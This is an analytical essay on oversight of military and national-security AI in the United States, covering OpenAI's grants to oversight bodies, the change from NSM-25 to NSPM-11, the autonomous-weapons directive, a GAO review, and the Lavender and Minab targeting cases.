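In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). OpenAI argues that small teams can't check systems that run at machine speed by hand. It plans to test tools that let reviewers trace how an AI system contributed to a government decision.

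A random sample can show that unlawful searches are uncommon, but it can easily miss the worst ones. If an agency makes a million searches and 20 are seriously abusive, a sample of 300 has only about a 0.6% chance of including any of the 20. Software that examines every search could find more of them. This doesn't always require advanced AI, since simply comparing access logs with expired permissions could catch the kind of unlawful access that the Dutch committee found.

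OpenAI also supplies the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, under an agreement described on OpenAI's website, so it could be helping reviewers examine decisions made with its own products. OpenAI could lose a contract if a review found that its model had misled officials. A review body that has built its work around free credits may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI while the credits last. The conflict of interest could affect a review without any bad intent, for example if a review tool summarises records using a model that misses the same things as the one under review.

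The company has anticipated some of this, saying that it isn't an oversight body, that the participating institutions will control the evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible. These promises are useful, but they don't remove the financial interest. The $5 million is about 40% of what the US oversight board had available to spend in 2023, so a poorly funded overseer would find that amount hard to refuse.

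An overseer could accept the training and still buy its review tools from a company that doesn't supply the agency. If the overseer used OpenAI's tool, it could first test the tool by planting known errors in old records and counting how many the tool found. The test should include equally hard-to-detect errors from OpenAI's models and a competitor's, because a tool that missed more of OpenAI's errors would be unsuitable for reviewing the company's own products.

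## Military and intelligence AI in the United States, and the review of targets

The federal rules on high-impact AI that apply to Homeland Security do not cover national security systems, which the US government uses for intelligence, military and similar work. Those systems had their own safeguards until June 2026, when President Trump withdrew the safeguards and ordered replacements. Some of these systems help choose whom or what to attack. A person cannot appeal against an air strike beforehand, so any protection must come from checks before the strike and from what the military learns afterwards.

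### The October 2024 framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Its safeguards were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which banned nine uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. A person had to stay involved in any action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could estimate how many civilians a strike would harm only if the agency had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

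Two of the nine bans added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful. All nine depended on the agency's "intent or purpose", so they did not cover a system that discriminated by accident.

The framework's high-impact category probably mattered more. It included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where that could affect their safety, liberty or ability to enter the country. The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it "significantly influences" the outcome of such an activity. That test is easier to meet than one requiring the AI to be a "principal basis" for the decision, so an agency would have found it harder to avoid the category by pointing out that an officer makes the final choice.

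Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency had to show that the system suited the task better than the alternatives and test it in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate it. The agency also had to check whether accuracy differed between demographic groups, train the operators and take steps against automation bias. It was not supposed to use a system that failed the test or whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

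An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, on much the same grounds as under the civilian rules in M-25-21 or to prevent exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to report each waiver within three days to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser. The public would learn only the total number of waivers each year.

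The provisions for contesting decisions were the weakest part. Agencies were supposed to tell federal employees when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, give them a way to dispute it. This let a soldier challenge an AI-assisted medical diagnosis but gave no such right to a foreigner whom an agency's software had classed as a terrorist. Agencies were also supposed to consider a general complaints procedure.

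The practices were due to apply from April 2025, so they had been in force for little more than 13 months when Trump rescinded them.

### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, replaced NSM-25 and its guidance with a policy built on four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
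- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers.
- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance at every level.

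When a commander is responsible instead of a committee, everybody knows who must answer for a bad strike. But a commander may not know how often the software is wrong, and usually answers to the superiors who asked for speed. The accountability pillar does not provide for the kind of independent inspection that Britain and the Netherlands use for their secret agencies. It also concentrates on Americans' rights, although most people the US military attacks are foreigners, whom the law of war still protects.

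| | October 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine, including untested estimates of civilian casualties | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Realistic test before any high-impact use | Rigorous testing, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Independent evaluation | Yes, where practicable | Not specified |
| Waivers of safeguards | Up to a year, with a public total | Left to later policy |
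| Appeals | Federal employees only | None |

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

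The government has a good argument. A commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier could switch off during a battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide what their armies may lawfully do. But the supplier may be the first to discover that its model has started to misidentify things, because it sees the same model fail for other customers, and it could no longer withdraw the model on its own authority. Contracts could require the supplier to report serious faults within hours, and a named officer to record why the military stopped or kept using the system.

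The memorandum set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for a revised weapons directive, a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive by early December, and it is unclear whether the governance policy is in force. How much of the old protection returns depends on that policy. Its drafters must stay as close to the civilian rules in M-25-21 as is "appropriate", so they could copy all seven of the civilian practices or decide that hardly any suit secret work.

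The administration explains its approach by saying that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals developed military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

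The complaint about bureaucracy may be right, but the White House published no evidence for it with the memorandum. The number of waivers agencies needed under the old framework could have provided some. If the practices had impeded critical operations so often that agencies needed hundreds of waivers, the case for scrapping the practices would have been strong, whereas it would have been hard to argue that the framework had slowed agencies down if they had needed only a few.

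### What the weapons directive covers

The framework left weapons to a separate policy, which the Department of Defense last updated in January 2023. That policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

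Liang notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A ship's captain may exercise judgment by deciding when to switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because nobody could approve each shot in time. The same reasoning is much less convincing for a weapon that searches for people in a town over several hours.

Testing has to be realistic and include opponents who try to fool the weapon. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator. The weapon's technology and data sources must be open to audit by the relevant staff.

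Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. A substantial change to the algorithm, the targets or the place of use requires another review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects rather than people.

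The directive covers much less of the software that only recommends targets, because it applies only to weapon systems. If a program suggests a building and an officer approves a missile strike on it, the missile is clearly a weapon but the program probably isn't. If the program counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules would apply but the senior review would not, because a person still selects the target. Software can therefore influence many decisions to attack without the senior review that an autonomous drone needs.

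CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. Sending every such program to three senior officials would probably overwhelm them, since developers may change the software weekly. Extending only the testing rules to this software would be more practical, and would address the main worry that nobody may have measured how often its recommendations are wrong.

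In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

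### The Accountability Office's review

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon follows its "Responsible AI" policy. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Individual services and agencies must apply the policy, while a small central division provides guidance and tools.

That division had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were incomplete. A council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties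 they had during that period.

Three people keeping track of 378 uses would have 126 each, which leaves less than two working days a year per use. Ten people would have nearly six days per use. The division isn't supposed to review every use itself, but the services depend on it for expertise, and officials told GAO they wanted more.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten projects, whose tasks included recognising targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

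- six had identified risks in using their system in operations;
- four said its requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets;
- three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment.

Assessments are meant to find risks, so the first result is less alarming than it sounds. The projects that reported none may deserve a closer look. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, since a system that passes its tests can fail later when the enemy changes its camouflage. But some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. GAO surveyed too few projects to estimate a rate for the whole department. Even if it had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects.

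The tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction, as GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ. In January 2026 the Pentagon also added to its meaning of "Responsible AI" the use of models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. A project could follow that part of the policy and still have no plan for monitoring errors.

### How people review a target

Before a planned strike, intelligence analysts and imagery specialists establish what is at the site. Targeting staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and choose a weapon and time. Lawyers give advice, and a commander decides whether to strike. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that an image and some initial intelligence are "just the start" of the work.

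These people do not all check the same thing. A lawyer can tell a commander that a naval headquarters is a lawful target, but will give the same answer if the building is a school that is wrongly listed in the file as a naval headquarters. Several people can approve a target in turn when only the first has checked the facts, because the others rely on the same database entry.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text says that a person currently initiates each action, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that a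 human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Both accounts can be true, because the passage about AI initiating actions is in a chapter on the future. But a monitor has a harder job than an approver, because the strike goes ahead if the monitor is distracted but not if the approver is.

### The allegations about Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

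The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were right. One officer said that from then on he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. People wrongly listed reportedly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had acquired a phone that a militant once used.

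The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

If the officers' figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. Checking that each target is a man would remove hardly any of them, because almost everyone on such a list is a man. A reviewer as careful as the one in the earlier examples, who rejects 90% of false alerts, would still leave about 370 of them on the list. These figures are for people on the list, not people the army attacked. They also depend on what counts as an error. The people in the reported sample were checked for links to Hamas, which a person can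 have without being a fighter whom an army may lawfully attack.

Lack of time need not have prevented longer checks. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in a month. The officers described the amount of checking as the army's choice, at least for people it was not fighting at that moment.

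The testimony is detailed and comes from several people, but they are anonymous and outsiders can't check the sample. No public investigation with access to the army's records seems to have settled the dispute. If the system logged when an analyst opened and approved each file, an investigator could work out the typical review time in an afternoon, which would settle much of the dispute.

### The school in Minab

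In an American strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. As Just Security explains, the same block still contained IRGC buildings that were lawful targets.

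The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most of what is public comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN, and other outlets have summarised those reports. The Bloomberg and CNN reports describe a series of missed chances.

| When | What reportedly happened | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Commercial satellite images showed new walls, a football pitch and play markings | Comparing new images with the target database |
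| 2019 | An analyst recorded changes at the site in a separate system | A link between the two systems |
| Later years | Staff reviewed the building again but did not update the database | A required fresh image at each review |
| Before the strike | Staff ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence | A named officer's written reason for each bypass |
| Before the strike | No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site | A compulsory check |

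The software involved was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff prepare lists of targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, it reduced hours of work to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

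Three people gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The accounts may differ because the platform was a different program from Maven, or because some staff did not know about the alerts. Better software could help if there was no warning, but if people overrode one to save time, the military needs a rule that keeps a target with old intelligence off the list until somebody has checked it again.

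Outdated records led to deadly mistakes before militaries used AI to prepare targets. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The Minab strike might therefore have happened without Maven. The anonymous accounts suggest that AI contributed by letting staff prepare far more targets in the time available and by giving them a reason to think that something else had checked the targets.

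American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This building had been in the same place for years and the United States chose when to start the war, so the military had more time to review the target than a commander under fire, who may have only seconds to decide. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, made the same distinction to Bloomberg. If it took 30 minutes to compare each of 1,000 fixed targets with a recent image, 50 analysts could have checked them all in one ten-hour day.

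A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't a criminal conviction, and the White House dismissed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A court would probably ask what the planners could reasonably have known, which would make the 2019 note important. The planners could say that the note was in a system they didn't use, but the military had set up the systems that way, and the school was visible in pictures that anyone could buy.

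### What can replace an appeal

The headteacher in Minab could have corrected the database with one phone call if she had known about the entry. Armies can get some of this information without revealing their targets by inviting schools, hospitals and aid groups to register their locations in advance. Registration doesn't reliably protect them. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, even though the charity had given them its coordinates. Registering sites also doesn't help a man whom software has flagged because of a second-hand phone.

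Specialists in civilian harm can do another part of what an appeal would do. The US military had assigned about 200 people to this work, according to ProPublica. They mapped where civilians were before an attack and investigated reports of harm afterwards. Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%, and the one at Central Command reportedly went from ten people to one. A specialist might have missed the school, but everyone else was mainly looking for the enemy, and the specialists' whole job was to look for civilians.

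Legal review is useful when the facts are right and the question is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It could also help when the facts are wrong if the file included the date of the newest image and any conflicting report, and if the lawyer refused to advise until somebody had resolved the conflict.

The Minab investigators traced the error back to 2019 by examining databases, targeting records, messages and computer logs. They did so after people had died, but logs can also prevent mistakes if somebody reads them between strikes. An officer who searched every night for approved targets with images more than a year old would have had a good chance of finding the school.

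Strike investigations also have weaknesses. The head of Central Command ordered the inquiry into his own command's strike. Officials say that investigators effectively finished it months ago, but the Pentagon has still not published the findings. Investigators look mainly at strikes that attract attention. Minab drew attention because so many children died in a recognisable building, but if a missile kills one man whom software misidentified as a militant, the military may count the strike as a success. Random checks would help find such errors. If 20 of 1,000 targets were wrong, a detailed review of 100 chosen at random would have nearly a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

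Near misses offer lessons with less harm than accidents. In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the Minab records and to those of an aborted military operation, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), cites CNN's account of the aborted operation, which involved an erroneous AI report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. No investigation has publicly confirmed this account. If it is true, the military should find out whether a routine check or one sceptical officer stopped the operation in time.

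Compensation is the weakest substitute. American law generally doesn't let foreigners claim for harm in combat. The Pentagon can make voluntary payments without admitting fault, and a 2019 law allowed up to $3 million a year for them. Paying $20,000 to each of 150 families would use up that sum. After the Belgrade bombing, by contrast, the United States paid China $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building. The difference reflects China's bargaining power more than the size of the loss. Larger automatic payments might give commanders a financial reason to check targets, but the money would come from a central budget rather than from the unit that made the mistake.

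### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

NSPM-11 claims that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", which is plausible. Software can compare every building on a target list with last week's images, which analysts rarely have time to do, and it doesn't get tired or angry. It could also search for people near a target just before a missile arrives. A ban on AI would not guarantee more careful targeting, since people bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without it.

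Published accuracy figures give the claim less support, but they are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so the gap may no longer exist. The figures also measure how well Maven recognises objects in pictures, such as lorries, which is a different task from establishing whether a building is still a barracks.

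Better accuracy may still not mean fewer deaths, because AI also increases the number of strikes an army can carry out. If $N$ is the number of targets and $e$ the share that are wrong, the expected number of wrongful strikes is

$$W = N \times e$$

Suppose a staff without AI can prepare 100 targets a day and gets 4% of them wrong, which leads to four wrongful strikes. With AI it can prepare 1,000 a day and gets 1% wrong, which leads to ten. The number of wrongful strikes falls only if the error rate drops by a larger factor than the number of targets grows. Supporters can answer that a faster campaign may end the war sooner and save lives overall. That may sometimes be true, but it is very hard to show for any particular war, and an army could get at least part of the benefit by using AI to check the same number of targets more carefully.

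Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags anything that might rule the target out. According to Zee News, it has already found some anomalies. The school may therefore not have been the only outdated entry. The tool could save civilians, but that will depend on how staff respond to its alerts on a day with a thousand targets to strike.
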